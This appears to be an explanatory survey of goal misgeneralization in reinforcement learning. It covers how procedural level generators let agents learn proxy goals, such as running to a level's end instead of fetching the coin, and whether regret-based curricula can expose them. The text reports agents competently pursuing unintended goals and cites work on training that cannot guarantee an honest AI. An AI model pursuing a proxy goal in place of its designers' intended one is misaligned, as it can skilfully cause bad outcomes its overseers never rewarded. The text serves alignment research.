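# Whether procedural level generators can express the levels that break proxy goals

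## How level generators create proxy goals

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, collects a numerical reward when it does what its designers want, and adjusts its behavior to collect more. An agent trained on a handful of fixed environments tends to memorize them, so researchers often use procedural generation, in which another program creates thousands of slightly different mazes, race tracks or game levels. This greatly improves the agent's skill but can leave it unclear what goal the agent has learned. The agent may learn to pursue something that the generator keeps the same in every level instead of the thing its designers reward.

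The *true goal* is the goal that the designers reward. A *proxy goal* is a different goal that leads to much the same behavior on the training levels. Training therefore does little or nothing to separate the two, and the difference appears later, on a level where they lead to different behavior.

### CoinRun

The best-known case comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to test how well agents handle levels they have never seen. The agent's character starts at the far left of the level, and a single coin sits at the far right. Fixed and moving obstacles lie between them, and touching one kills the character. The coin is the only source of reward. An episode, or one attempt at a level, ends when the character dies, collects the coin or uses up 1,000 time steps.

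CoinRun's generator builds each level from a seed, a number that fixes all the random choices, and there are 2^32 seeds, about 4.3 billion. For each level it picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, which determines the number of sections, their length and height, and how often obstacles appear. Training on many levels kept agents from relying on memorization. Agents trained on only 100 levels finished about 67% of unseen levels, while agents trained on about two million, with a new level in nearly every episode, finished up to 98%, depending on the neural network. But the unseen levels also had the coin at the right-hand end, so an agent could score 98% either by heading for the coin or by heading right and ignoring it.

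In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) tested which goal an agent learns. They trained one on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps, always with the coin at the end, and then moved the coin to a random reachable spot. The agent still avoided obstacles as well as before, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. In recordings of an agent with the same training, on the web page *coinrun videos*, the agent dodges the monsters, reaches the end, and has earned nothing when the time runs out. The agent in the paper missed the coin less often than a policy that ignored coins would have, by the researchers' calculation, so it was perhaps not wholly indifferent to coins, but getting them was clearly not its goal.

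This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which the agent stays competent on new levels but pursues a proxy goal. Langosco and colleagues contrast it with the more familiar failure in which an agent acts incompetently in unfamiliar settings. They consider goal misgeneralization more dangerous because an agent that skillfully pursues the wrong goal can cause arbitrarily bad outcomes. The reward function did not cause the failure, since it rewarded only collecting coins throughout.

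The hundred thousand training levels varied enough to teach jumping and dodging, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. Running to the end and fetching the coin therefore earned the same reward on every level, so further levels from the same generator could not have favored one over the other. Langosco and colleagues point out that the failure requires some variety, because an agent trained without it memorizes sequences of moves and has no general skill to apply to the wrong goal. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure.

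CoinRun puts its coin at the far right of every level, but platform games don't have to. In the paper that introduced CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues also describe a related game, CoinRun-Platforms, whose generator scatters several coins across the level, so the agent sometimes has to retrace its steps. An agent that only ran right would do badly there. Cobbe and colleagues wanted CoinRun to be a game that existing algorithms could master, which may be why they kept its layout so simple.

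### Which proxy the agent picks up

A fixed feature makes a proxy possible but does not determine which proxy the agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues gave CoinRun an end wall that the character could walk through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached this wall, it passed through and kept moving right, so its policy amounted to "move right" and not "go to the wall". Yet the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, so the policy and the critic had learned different proxies.

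A goal's appearance can mislead an agent, just as its location can. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the reward was always a yellow diagonal line at a random place in a maze. When the agent then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time, favoring color over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found by contrast that shape tended to count for more than color. Their agents learned to reach an object of one fixed shape and color (some then learned a second object), with a new 8 × 8 maze in every episode, and then chose between pairs of other objects. One score per object predicted which of two objects an agent would pick more often in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing. Training had left open whether the goal was "cross", "red" or "red cross", so the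 agents' choices depended on the biases of the network and the learning algorithm, with different results in the two experiments.

A generator can also create a proxy through the ratio of objects in its levels, rather than by fixing a feature in place. Langosco and colleagues built a maze game in which the agent collects keys, uses them to open chests, and earns reward only for the chests. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. On test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to gather every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned this proxy partly because keys turn up more often than rewards, which makes collecting them easier to learn.

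### Levels, goals and regret

The designers of an environment leave some of its features open, such as where the walls stand or where the agent starts. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) calls these the free parameters. One setting of all of them, written θ (theta), gives one concrete environment, or *level*. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues) gives an arrangement of blocks and a race track as examples. The *parameter space*, written Θ (capital theta), is the set of all levels that the parameters can describe. A *level generator* draws levels from this space with some probabilities, and it may give many of them probability zero. The space and the generator are easy to confuse because a single piece of code often defines both.

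A *policy*, π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Its *return* on a level is the total reward it collects there, with later rewards counting for less. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, write V^R(π; θ) for the expected return of policy π on level θ under the goal R. *Regret* is the return of the best possible policy on a level minus the return of the agent's policy:

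G^R(π; θ) = max V^R(π′; θ) − V^R(π; θ), with the maximum over all policies π′.

An agent that fails an impossible level has zero regret, because no policy could have done better. High regret is therefore a more reliable sign than a low score that the agent still has something to learn.

Now let R be the true goal and R̃ the proxy. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal:

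arg max V^R̃(π; θ) ⊆ arg max V^R(π; θ).

In a three-by-three maze with no inner walls, a mouse starts in the bottom-right cell and a piece of cheese lies in the top-left one. The true goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy is to reach the top-left corner. Every shortest route to the corner is also a shortest route to the cheese, so a policy that aims for the corner earns the maximum reward. More training on this level would provide no signal to correct it.

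A level is *distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy does badly by the true goal. In the formal version, "badly" means that the policy falls short of the best possible return by more than a constant C, which may be zero:

arg max V^R̃(π; θ) ⊄ arg-C-max V^R(π; θ),

where the right-hand side is the set of policies within C of the best. In the same small maze, put the mouse in the bottom-left cell and the cheese in the bottom-right. The cheese is two steps to the right and the corner two steps up. Suppose that the cheese is worth 1, that taking it ends the episode, and that each step after the first multiplies its worth by 0.9. The best policy earns 0.9. A policy that goes up to the corner and stays there is optimal for the proxy and earns nothing, so its regret is 0.9. A policy that calls at the corner and then walks on to the cheese is just as good by the proxy; it needs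 six steps, earns about 0.59 and has a regret of about 0.31.

That spread explains the word "some" in the definition. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' full term for such levels is "possibly" distinguishing, because training on them penalizes some ways of pursuing the proxy but may not penalize the way a particular agent has learned. Moving the cheese is not always enough to make a level distinguishing. If walls seal the cheese off completely, every policy earns zero under the true goal, so all policies are equally optimal and the level is non-distinguishing wherever the cheese lies.

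Alpha (α) is the share of distinguishing levels in the underlying training distribution. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe the altered games of Langosco and colleagues as the case α = 0.

### How training methods choose levels

The simplest way to choose training levels is *domain randomization*, which draws them from a fixed distribution regardless of how the agent is doing. In an early robotics example, *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017) trained a network on simulated pictures to locate objects on a table, and the network then located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. Each picture randomized, among other things, the textures, the lights, the camera's position and the number of distracting objects. The height of the table stayed fixed because positions were estimated from one uncalibrated camera. That was a sensible decision,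 and every generator involves similar ones. Dennis and colleagues use "domain randomization" for uniform sampling over the whole of Θ, as do Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) in *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, while Abdel Sadek and colleagues apply it to any fixed distribution. The wider sense is more useful for discussing proxy goals, because a uniform draw gives every level in the space some chance, but other fixed distributions can give most levels zero probability.

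*Unsupervised environment design* (UED) replaces the fixed distribution with an automatic designer that keeps choosing levels in response to the agent, often those with high regret. Dennis and colleagues, who introduced the idea, ask the developer only for an environment with free parameters, such as a navigation task in which the obstacles can go anywhere, and the method sets those parameters. In their version, PAIRED, the designer trains alongside two agents and earns reward when the second outscores the first. The gap between their scores approximates regret, which usually can't be computed exactly, and it steers the designer away from impossible levels, where both agents score the same. Later methods keep a store of levels. The replay method that Jiang and colleagues analyze returns to high-regret levels that a generator has already produced, and ACCEL also makes random changes to stored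 levels, drawn from an *edit distribution*.

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) presents UED as a game between a teacher that picks levels and a student that plays them, with domain randomization as the special case where the teacher values all levels equally. The teacher can score levels by regret or by other measures such as learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the student's success rate on a level. Learnability is highest for levels the student wins half the time. Whichever score it uses, the teacher picks levels from Θ, which a person defined beforehand.

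### Outside the space, never drawn, rarely drawn

Asking whether a level generator could have produced a level to correct an agent's learned proxy conflates three situations with different remedies. A 13 × 13 maze, the size that Abdel Sadek and colleagues use, is enough to distinguish them. The mouse's proxy is again the top-left corner.

Suppose the programmer makes the walls and the mouse's starting cell free parameters but hard-codes the cheese in the corner. A level with the cheese elsewhere is then *outside the parameter space*, meaning that no setting of the parameters describes it. No sampling, replay or search can find such a level until someone adds a parameter for the cheese's position.

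Suppose instead that the cheese's position is a parameter and the generator always sets it to the corner. The space now includes the levels that would break the proxy, but the generator never draws them, because it puts the cheese in each of the other 168 cells with probability zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues wrote such a generator. It puts the cheese in the corner, turns each remaining cell into a wall with probability 25%, and places the mouse in an open cell. Drawing more samples from it won't produce the missing levels, and neither will replay, which only reuses levels the generator has produced. A method that can reach levels another way, such as by editing a level to move the cheese, might still find them.

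Their other generator scatters walls the same way but puts the cheese in any open cell. If it chooses uniformly among the open cells, then by symmetry each of the 169 cells holds the cheese with probability 1/169, or about 0.6%, and 168 out of 169 levels break the proxy because the cheese is away from the corner. To make such levels *rarely drawn*, Abdel Sadek and colleagues mix the two generators, using the second with probability α, which they set as low as 1 in 100,000. At that setting, 100,000 levels include on average about one with the cheese away from the corner. The agent may still learn to go to the corner even though the generator does produce the corrective level, because one failure in 100,000 hardly lowers its average return.

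Under domain randomization, it makes no difference to an agent whether a level is outside the parameter space Θ or inside it with probability zero, because α is 0 in both cases. The distinction matters only when someone tries to fix the training, and even then, which case applies can depend on how Θ is defined. If Θ is the set of CoinRun's seeds, a level with the coin in the middle is outside the space, because none of the 4.3 billion seeds produces one. If Θ is the set of all layouts that the game's rules allow, the same level is inside the space, but the generator never draws it.

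The maze game in Procgen is a clearer example. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a suite of 16 procedurally generated games for testing generalization. The maze generator puts the cheese at a random spot. Langosco and colleagues fixed the cheese in the upper right corner, and their agent learned to go to that corner and ignored cheese anywhere else. This one change to the generator had removed every level that could have taught the agent to seek the cheese instead of the corner. According to Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, Procgen's generation logic has "maximal freedom, subject to basic design constraints". In CoinRun, another of the 16 games, the coin's position is one of those constraints.

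### Four views

There are four main views on what to do about this. The first is that the parameter space sets the limit, so a proxy that no describable level can expose will survive any method of choosing levels. The second is that an adversarial designer searching for high regret across a broad enough space should find the distinguishing levels even if no one has identified the proxy. Supporters of a third approach would replace the fixed space with environments that language models write as code, as in OMNI-EPIC, which Furelos-Blanco and colleagues cite as an example. The distant aim of this approach is *Darwin completeness*, the ability of a generator to create any possible learning environment. The fourth view is that the remedy lies outside the generator, for instance in an agent that detects an unfamiliar situation and asks an expert what to do. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to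 this line of work for cases where every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing.

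## The view that the parameter space limits which proxies can be exposed

The best argument for this view is a short proof from the definitions of regret and non-distinguishing levels. It shows that if no level in Θ distinguishes a proxy goal from the true goal, no curriculum (schedule of training levels) can penalize an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly.

### The zero-regret proof

Suppose that every level in Θ is non-distinguishing for the true goal R and the proxy R̃.

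1. For each level θ, take a policy that earns the highest possible return under the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the agent can observe which level it is in, so a single policy, π̃, can behave on each level like the policy taken for that level. This π̃ is optimal for the proxy everywhere.
2. Because every level is non-distinguishing, π̃ is also optimal for the true goal everywhere. Its return V^R(π̃; θ) equals the maximum, so its regret G^R(π̃; θ) is 0 for every θ in Θ.
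3. Let Λ (capital lambda) be any probability distribution over Θ. Regret under Λ is the average regret on levels drawn from it, so G^R(π̃; Λ) = E[G^R(π̃; θ)] = 0. No other policy has a higher average return under Λ, because none has a higher return on any single level.
4. An adversary that searches for the distribution with the highest regret finds that the maximum of G^R(π̃; Λ) over all Λ is 0. Regret is never negative, so no policy has a better worst case. Regret-based UED tries to minimize the agent's maximum regret, and π̃ does so perfectly.

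A curriculum is a sequence of distributions Λ₁, Λ₂ and so on. Step 3 applies to each of them, even if the designer picks each one after watching the agent play. This holds whether the designer scores levels by return, regret or learnability, because the score only affects which levels the agent plays, and π̃ earns the maximum on all of them. For the same reason, it holds even if a bad estimate of regret causes the designer to replay some levels too often.

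An empty three-by-three maze with the cheese fixed in the top-left corner has eight levels, one for each cell where the mouse can start. A mouse that starts next to the cheese can earn at most 1, and one that starts in the opposite corner needs four steps and can earn at most 0.9³, or about 0.73. A policy that heads for the top-left corner earns these maximum returns. A designer who serves only the hardest level lowers the agent's return to 0.73, but a policy that seeks the cheese itself also earns 0.73 there, so the regret is still zero.

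Real agents pursue their proxies imperfectly. A mouse that heads for the corner and sometimes gets stuck behind a wall has positive regret, and more training will help it. But the skill it lacks is getting around walls, which it can learn without ever pursuing cheese.

Step 1 can fail when the agent sees only part of the level, because there may be no policy that is optimal on every level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call the unavoidable loss *irreducible regret*. But seeing only part of the level doesn't separate the proxy from the true goal in the maze with the fixed cheese. The proxy gives a reward of 1 for first reaching the corner, and the true goal gives a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, which is in the corner. Every policy therefore gets the same return under both goals, so the two goals rank all policies identically no matter how much the agent can see.

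Near-ties have a similar effect. If every proxy-optimal policy comes within C of the best true return on every level, then π̃ has a regret of at most C under every distribution. Training that stops within C of the optimum may therefore produce π̃.

The proof also works for a smaller set than Θ, such as the levels that a generator draws with positive probability, provided the training method has no other source of levels.

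### What the main positive result assumes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who provide the most direct evidence that regret-based training can prevent goal misgeneralization, accept that the parameter space limits which proxies can be exposed. They assume "the ability to train in distinguishing levels, once identified", but not that anyone knows the proxy beforehand. They consider this realistic because simulators, generative environment models and learned world models can supply a very wide range of situations. They write that other assumptions may be necessary if all the levels accessible before deployment are non-distinguishing.

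Their formal setting includes the same assumption. They describe deployment as a shift from a training distribution, with a share α of distinguishing levels, to a deployment distribution with a larger share β. Both are distributions over the same Θ. Since β > α ≥ 0, Θ must contain some distinguishing levels. Their theorem that minimizing the maximum regret guards against goal misgeneralization therefore covers only shifts within Θ. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues set the same limit when they describe the goal of UED as training agents that generalize "across all possible parameterizations".

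In the small maze, suppose the cheese is in the top-left corner on every level in Θ, and the agent is then deployed on a level outside Θ, with the mouse in the bottom-left cell and the cheese in the bottom-right. A policy that goes to the top-left corner and stays there has a regret of 0.9 on this level, while a policy that goes to the cheese has zero regret. Both policies have zero regret on every level in Θ, so they satisfy the same guarantees about regret within Θ.

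Those who stress the parameter space and those who trust an adversarial designer therefore agree on the mathematics. They disagree about how often a parameter space that someone would use in practice lacks the levels that would expose a proxy goal. OMNI-EPIC treats predefined parameters as too confining, which is a reason to generate environments as code.

### What the documented cases held fixed

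In the experiments on goal misgeneralization, the variable that training tied to the true goal is usually easy to name. The first four cases below come from Langosco and colleagues, and the fifth comes from Abdel Sadek and colleagues.

| Environment | Tie during training | Test that broke the tie | What agents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin is always at the right-hand end | Coin at a random reachable spot | Generally ran past the coin to the end |
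| Maze I | The cheese is always in the upper right corner | Cheese at a random spot | Went to the corner |
| Maze II | The rewarded object is always both yellow and a line | A yellow gem and a red line | Chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102) |
| Keys and Chests | There are always twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Gathered every key before opening the last chest |
| Cheese on a Dish | The cheese and a dish share a cell | Cheese and dish placed independently | Went for the dish, if training had too few levels that separated the two |

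CoinRun's original generator tied the coin to the end of the level. In the Procgen paper, Cobbe and colleagues write that the suite's generators usually place objects uniformly at random over the valid locations, with occasional game-specific constraints. Their list of what the CoinRun generator controls covers the number and types of platform sections, the locations of crates, and the locations and types of obstacles, but not the coin's position.

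The researchers made the other four ties on purpose, so these experiments are good evidence of what a tie can do but not of how often designers create one by accident. They also show that the limit isn't fixed, since a small change to the generator, such as letting the coin's position vary, would remove each tie. But a designer who hasn't noticed a tie won't know to make that change, and whether designers can know in advance which variables they need to vary is a separate question.

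Keys and Chests fits the proof only approximately. An agent that prioritizes keys collects them earlier than it should and loses some discounted reward, even on levels where chests are plentiful. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who trained on their own version with 3 keys and 10 chests, call such levels "approximately non-distinguishing" and note that an unlucky layout can put a key-collecting policy at a significant disadvantage. So training penalized the proxy, but only weakly. Langosco and colleagues' agent also learned a rather crude proxy. The game displays collected keys in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to collect those while chests remained unopened.

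### What decides between tied goals

The proof doesn't show that an agent will learn the proxy. A policy that seeks the cheese also has zero regret on every level, so the reward favors neither. What the agent learns then depends on *inductive bias*, the tendency of a network and its learning algorithm to find some solutions more easily than others. Langosco and colleagues likewise hold that an ambiguous reward makes goal misgeneralization unavoidable only if the inductive biases don't match the intended behavior.

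Maze II is the best-studied example. The agent chose the gem over the red line 89% of the time, excluding mazes where it had to cross the line to reach the gem. Calling that choice a mistake requires an assumption about what the designer wanted, since the reward had never distinguished lines from yellow things.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) investigated why agents chose the gem. They noticed that shrinking the picture to the agent's 64 × 64 pixels made the lines invisible about half the time, but the gems only about 20% of the time, so some of the original preference may have come from agents that couldn't see the line. They redrew the objects in pure colors, used 5 × 5 mazes without dead ends, and trained more than 1,000 agents in this simpler setting. Most of the first 100, which differed only in their random seed,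 still strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, though several had no preference. But when the line was green, many chose the line.

The agents' apparent general preference for color over shape seems to come from how computers store color. Yellow is a mixture of red and green with no blue, so an agent can learn to spot a yellow line through either the red or the green channel. On a black background, an agent that relies on the red channel can see a yellow gem but not a green line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds and found that they split roughly evenly between a red line and a green one. An agent's choice between those lines explained a little over half of the variation in its preference between the yellow gem and the red line (R² = 0.56). The apparent preference for color was therefore largely an arbitrary choice of channel, which could come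 out differently with another seed.

The original experiment is thus weaker evidence of a preference for color in neural networks than it first appears, but the larger one supports the proof's main point. All the agents in a batch trained on levels from the same generator, and none of those levels rewarded one of these preferences over another. Some of the results were also rare. Of 512 agents that learned to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line, so a handful of training runs would probably not have produced one like it.

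An agent's training history also matters. When Brown and Young trained agents on one object and then a second, the agents kept their preferences for the first object's features, even when the second lacked them. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents came to value it more, and they valued the second object's new feature less than they otherwise would have. Reversing the order of the stages could significantly change the final preferences.

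No curriculum can penalize π̃ within a space of non-distinguishing levels, but the order of the levels might still affect which of several equally rewarded policies the agent learns. Brown and Young didn't test this directly, because their two stages rewarded different objects. Designers can also influence the bias through what the agent observes. In Cheese on a Dish, Abdel Sadek and colleagues used six channels of the observation to show the dish and only one to show the cheese, because they wanted agents to favor the dish. In principle, a designer could instead give more channels to the feature that belongs to the true goal, but would first have to work out which feature that is.

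In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a result about honesty that has a similar structure. They show that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the agent's behavior is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback in training is always correct. They consider an AI system that answers questions about the weather, using reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers can check its answers about temperature but have no measurements of sunshine. The system may learn to report what it believes or to give the answers that humans would judge to be true. These two behaviors can receive the same scores throughout training and differ later.

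The obstacle there is what the developers can observe, whereas in the mazes it is which levels exist. In both cases, though, training can't distinguish between two policies that score equally well. It may still produce an honest agent, or a mouse that wants cheese, but the developers can't count on it.

### An example about capability

The last example concerns skill rather than goals. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, introduced ACCEL and tested it on BipedalWalker, in which a simulated two-legged robot has to walk across rough terrain. The full parameter space has eight parameters, three of which describe stairs. For a comparison with an earlier method, they used a smaller space of five parameters, covering only stumps, pits and ground roughness. ACCEL edits a BipedalWalker level by raising or lowering one parameter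 by a fixed amount, so no series of edits in the smaller space can produce stairs.

Parker-Holder and colleagues took agents from ten training runs after 50,000 updates and tested them on each type of obstacle separately. The ACCEL agents solved 44% of the stump levels, 61% of the pit levels and 73% of the rough-ground levels, but only 12% of the stairs levels. An agent trained by replaying randomly generated levels, without edits, solved 2% of the stairs levels. ACCEL's advantage therefore carried over to stairs, which were outside its parameter space, but its agents did far worse on them than on the obstacles they had practiced.

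These agents had never encountered stairs and mostly couldn't climb them, but nothing suggests that they were pursuing a proxy. The gap may also overstate the effect of leaving stairs out, because stairs are hard even for agents that have trained on them. When Parker-Holder and colleagues used all eight parameters, ACCEL's best version had an average return of about 92 on stairs after 30,000 updates, compared with 133 on pits, 189 on stumps and 249 on rough ground. These figures are returns rather than success rates and come from shorter training, so they can't show how much of the shortfall on stairs came from the missing parameters.

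## The view that an adversary searching a broad space is enough

Supporters of this view think that if the parameter space contains levels that would expose a proxy, a search for high regret will find them, even if the generator hardly ever draws one. For example, an agent that runs to the corner of every maze earns almost nothing when the cheese is elsewhere, although another policy could have earned nearly the maximum. Its regret on those mazes is therefore very high, and the search will keep presenting them until the agent goes for the cheese.

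Abdel Sadek and colleagues make the fullest case for this view, with two theorems and maze experiments. They also expect the approach to improve as AI does, because a more capable system should be better at finding or constructing the rare levels on which an agent fails. Their argument depends on the reward being correct on every level the search finds.

### Why a high average return permits the proxy

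Ordinary training optimizes for the average return over a fixed distribution of levels. Finite training never fully reaches the maximum, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that it ends at a policy whose average return is within ε (epsilon) of it. They scale the rewards so that every return lies between 0 and 1. As before, the share of distinguishing levels is α in training and a larger β in deployment, and C is the loss that some proxy-optimal policy exceeds on each distinguishing level. The other levels are non-distinguishing.

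*Theorem 1.* If α ≤ ε, then some policy has an average return in training within ε of the best, is optimal for the proxy in deployment, and falls more than βC short of the best true return there.

The proof constructs such a policy. On each distinguishing level, it acts as a policy that is optimal for the proxy but loses more than C by the true goal. By the definition of a distinguishing level, such a policy exists. On every other level, it acts as any policy that is optimal for the proxy. In training, it loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α, which is no more than ε. In deployment, it loses more than C on a share β of the levels, so its average loss is more than βC.

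In one example, α = 0.02, ε = 0.05, the best policy earns 0.9 on every level, and 95% of the deployment levels are distinguishing. A policy that runs to the corner and stays there also earns 0.9 if the cheese is in the corner, but earns nothing otherwise.

| Policy | Average return in training (α = 0.02) | Average return in deployment (β = 0.95) | Highest regret on any level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the cheese | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
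| Goes to the corner and stays | 0.882 | 0.045 | 0.9 |

The corner policy is 0.018 below the best average in training. This is within the tolerance of 0.05, so training may end with that policy, even though it is 0.855 below the best in deployment.

When α is greater than ε, the theorem no longer applies, but the agent isn't necessarily safe. With α = 0.1 and the same ε, the corner policy falls 0.09 short in training, which is too much for training to end with that policy. But a policy that ignores the cheese on half of the distinguishing levels falls only 0.045 short, so training could still end with that one.

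Theorem 1 is about what training could produce. Which of those outcomes is likely again depends on inductive bias. Brown and Young have tried to predict an agent's preferences by modeling how a few underlying variables change during training, instead of simulating the whole network.

### Why a low worst-case regret rules it out

The alternative is to minimize the agent's worst-case regret, a criterion that Abdel Sadek and colleagues trace to a 1951 paper by Leonard Savage. For each policy, an adversary picks the distribution over Θ on which that policy has the highest regret. The goal of training is to find the policy with the lowest worst-case regret.

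*Theorem 2.* If a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible, then its return is within ε of the best under every deployment distribution over Θ.

The proof is one line, where Λ ranges over all distributions on Θ:

G^R(π; Λ_deploy) ≤ max_Λ G^R(π; Λ) ≤ min_π′ max_Λ G^R(π′; Λ) + ε = ε.

The first step holds because the adversary could have picked the deployment distribution, so regret under that distribution can't exceed the worst case. This step requires deployment to stay inside Θ. The second step restates the assumption about π. The last step holds because the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero when the agent can observe which level it is in.

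In the example, the corner policy has a regret of 0.9 on some levels, far above the tolerance of 0.05, so Theorem 2 rules it out. This holds however rarely the generator draws those levels, because α doesn't appear in the theorem. The proxy doesn't appear in it either, so the designers don't need to identify it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy that comes within ε of the best return under every distribution over Θ must have a worst-case regret within ε of the lowest possible.

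However, an ε of 0.05 is much harder to achieve in Theorem 2 than in Theorem 1. An agent can be within 0.05 of the best average while failing completely on one level in 20, but a worst-case regret of 0.05 rules out such a failure on any level. Training therefore needs an adversary that finds the levels with high regret. If the adversary only gets within δ of the highest regret, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + δ. An adversary that never finds a maze with the cheese away from the corner misses the corner policy's regret of 0.9, so δ is 0.9 and the guarantee is almost worthless.

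Even a small regret can matter. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that results stated relative to the best possible return can't distinguish suboptimal outcomes from catastrophic ones. They propose first comparing an agent with what would happen if nobody deployed it. Suppose the best agent would achieve a value of 1 and having no agent would give 0.97. An agent with a regret of 0.05 would achieve 0.95, which could satisfy a guarantee of small regret but would leave people worse off than having no agent.

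### The maze experiments

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared domain randomization with regret-based training in three games on 13 × 13 grids. In Cheese in the Corner, the proxy goal is to reach the top-left corner. In Cheese on a Dish, reaching either the cheese or the dish ends the episode, so an agent that reaches the dish first can't get the cheese. In Keys and Chests, each chest is worth 1, and the distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests instead of 3 keys and 10 chests. An episode lasts at most 128 steps.

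They varied α from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tried 0 and 1. After 200 million steps of training (400 million in Keys and Chests), they measured the agent's return on 256 distinguishing levels. Incompetence could also have caused low scores, so they checked that agents did well on non-distinguishing levels and that agents with low true returns on distinguishing levels had high proxy returns.

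One of the regret-based methods was Jiang and colleagues' version of *prioritized level replay*, which keeps a store of 4,096 levels. In about two-thirds of rounds, it draws new levels from the underlying generator and has the agent play them without learning from them. It estimates the agent's regret on each and keeps the levels with the highest estimates. In the remaining rounds, the agent trains on stored levels, mostly those with high regret, and the method updates its estimates.

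The other method, ACCEL, does the same and also makes 12 small random changes to each level the agent has just trained on. In the main experiments, these edits could add or remove walls and move the mouse, but they could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. In Cheese in the Corner, for example, they never moved the cheese. They could still create more distinguishing levels from an existing one, by producing new mazes with the cheese in the same unusual place.

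Both methods need an estimate of regret. The researchers tried two:

- The first takes the best return that the agent has ever achieved on the level and subtracts its latest average return. It works in any game, because it uses only the agent's own scores.
- The second computes the exact best return and subtracts the latest average. In the two cheese games, an algorithm finds the length d of the shortest path to the cheese, and the best return is 0.999^(d − 1), or about 0.98 for a cheese 20 steps away. In Keys and Chests, it compares 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and chests.

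Abdel Sadek and colleagues included the exact calculation to simulate a better estimator than is available in practice.

### Results

In Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, agents trained with domain randomization pursued the proxy until about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1% was enough to prevent this. Langosco and colleagues had found that 2% was enough in CoinRun, but they hadn't tried smaller shares above zero.

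Regret-based training usually needed far fewer levels that break the proxy goal. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method was robust when these levels made up 1% of the total, and some were robust at lower shares, though some agents still missed the cheese in certain places. ACCEL with exact regret did best and was robust in all three games at every positive share (α) tested, down to 1 in 100,000. Replay with estimated regret was the least robust of the regret-based methods overall.

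When only 1 in 100,000 mazes came from the generator that scatters the cheese, ACCEL received very few of them. A run of 200 million steps uses roughly 1.6 million mazes, if each of the 256 parallel copies of the game gets a fresh maze every 128 steps, so only about 16 would have come from that generator. Under domain randomization, the agent plays each of those mazes once, whereas ACCEL can store the maze, train the agent on it repeatedly and fill its store with edited copies.

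All the regret-based methods did worse as α fell, contrary to what Theorem 2 would predict for a perfect adversary. At α = 0 there were no distinguishing levels to store or copy, and ACCEL could prevent the failure only when the researchers gave it edits that create them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call for methods with better convergence and cite *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) as work in that direction.

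The comparison may seem unfair to domain randomization because, although all the methods trained on the same number of steps, the regret-based runs took about twice as long. In those runs, the agent also had to play levels just so the method could score them. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers therefore ran domain randomization for up to 1.5 billion steps. With 0.1% distinguishing levels, its agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish after the first 200 million steps. This fits Theorem 1, since longer training should reduce ε. With smaller shares of distinguishing levels, domain randomization still performed worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods had after 200 million.

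The necessary share also depends on how strongly the agent's observations favor the proxy. With the dish shown in one channel instead of six, every method in Cheese on a Dish was somewhat robust even at small α, including domain randomization. Adding channels for the dish made domain randomization much more likely to fail but had little effect on the regret-based methods, which still selected distinguishing levels at about the same rate. A designer therefore shouldn't treat 10% and 1% as general thresholds, because they are specific to these games and networks.

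These appear to be the only experiments so far that test regret-based training against a proxy goal. They are good evidence that regret can amplify rare levels in small mazes. But the researchers knew the proxy in each game and built a generator to expose it, though the training methods did not use that knowledge.

### When the regret estimate is wrong

The clearest failure was in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL did worse than domain randomization when it used estimated regret. It succeeded in the same game when it used exact regret, so the estimate caused the failure.

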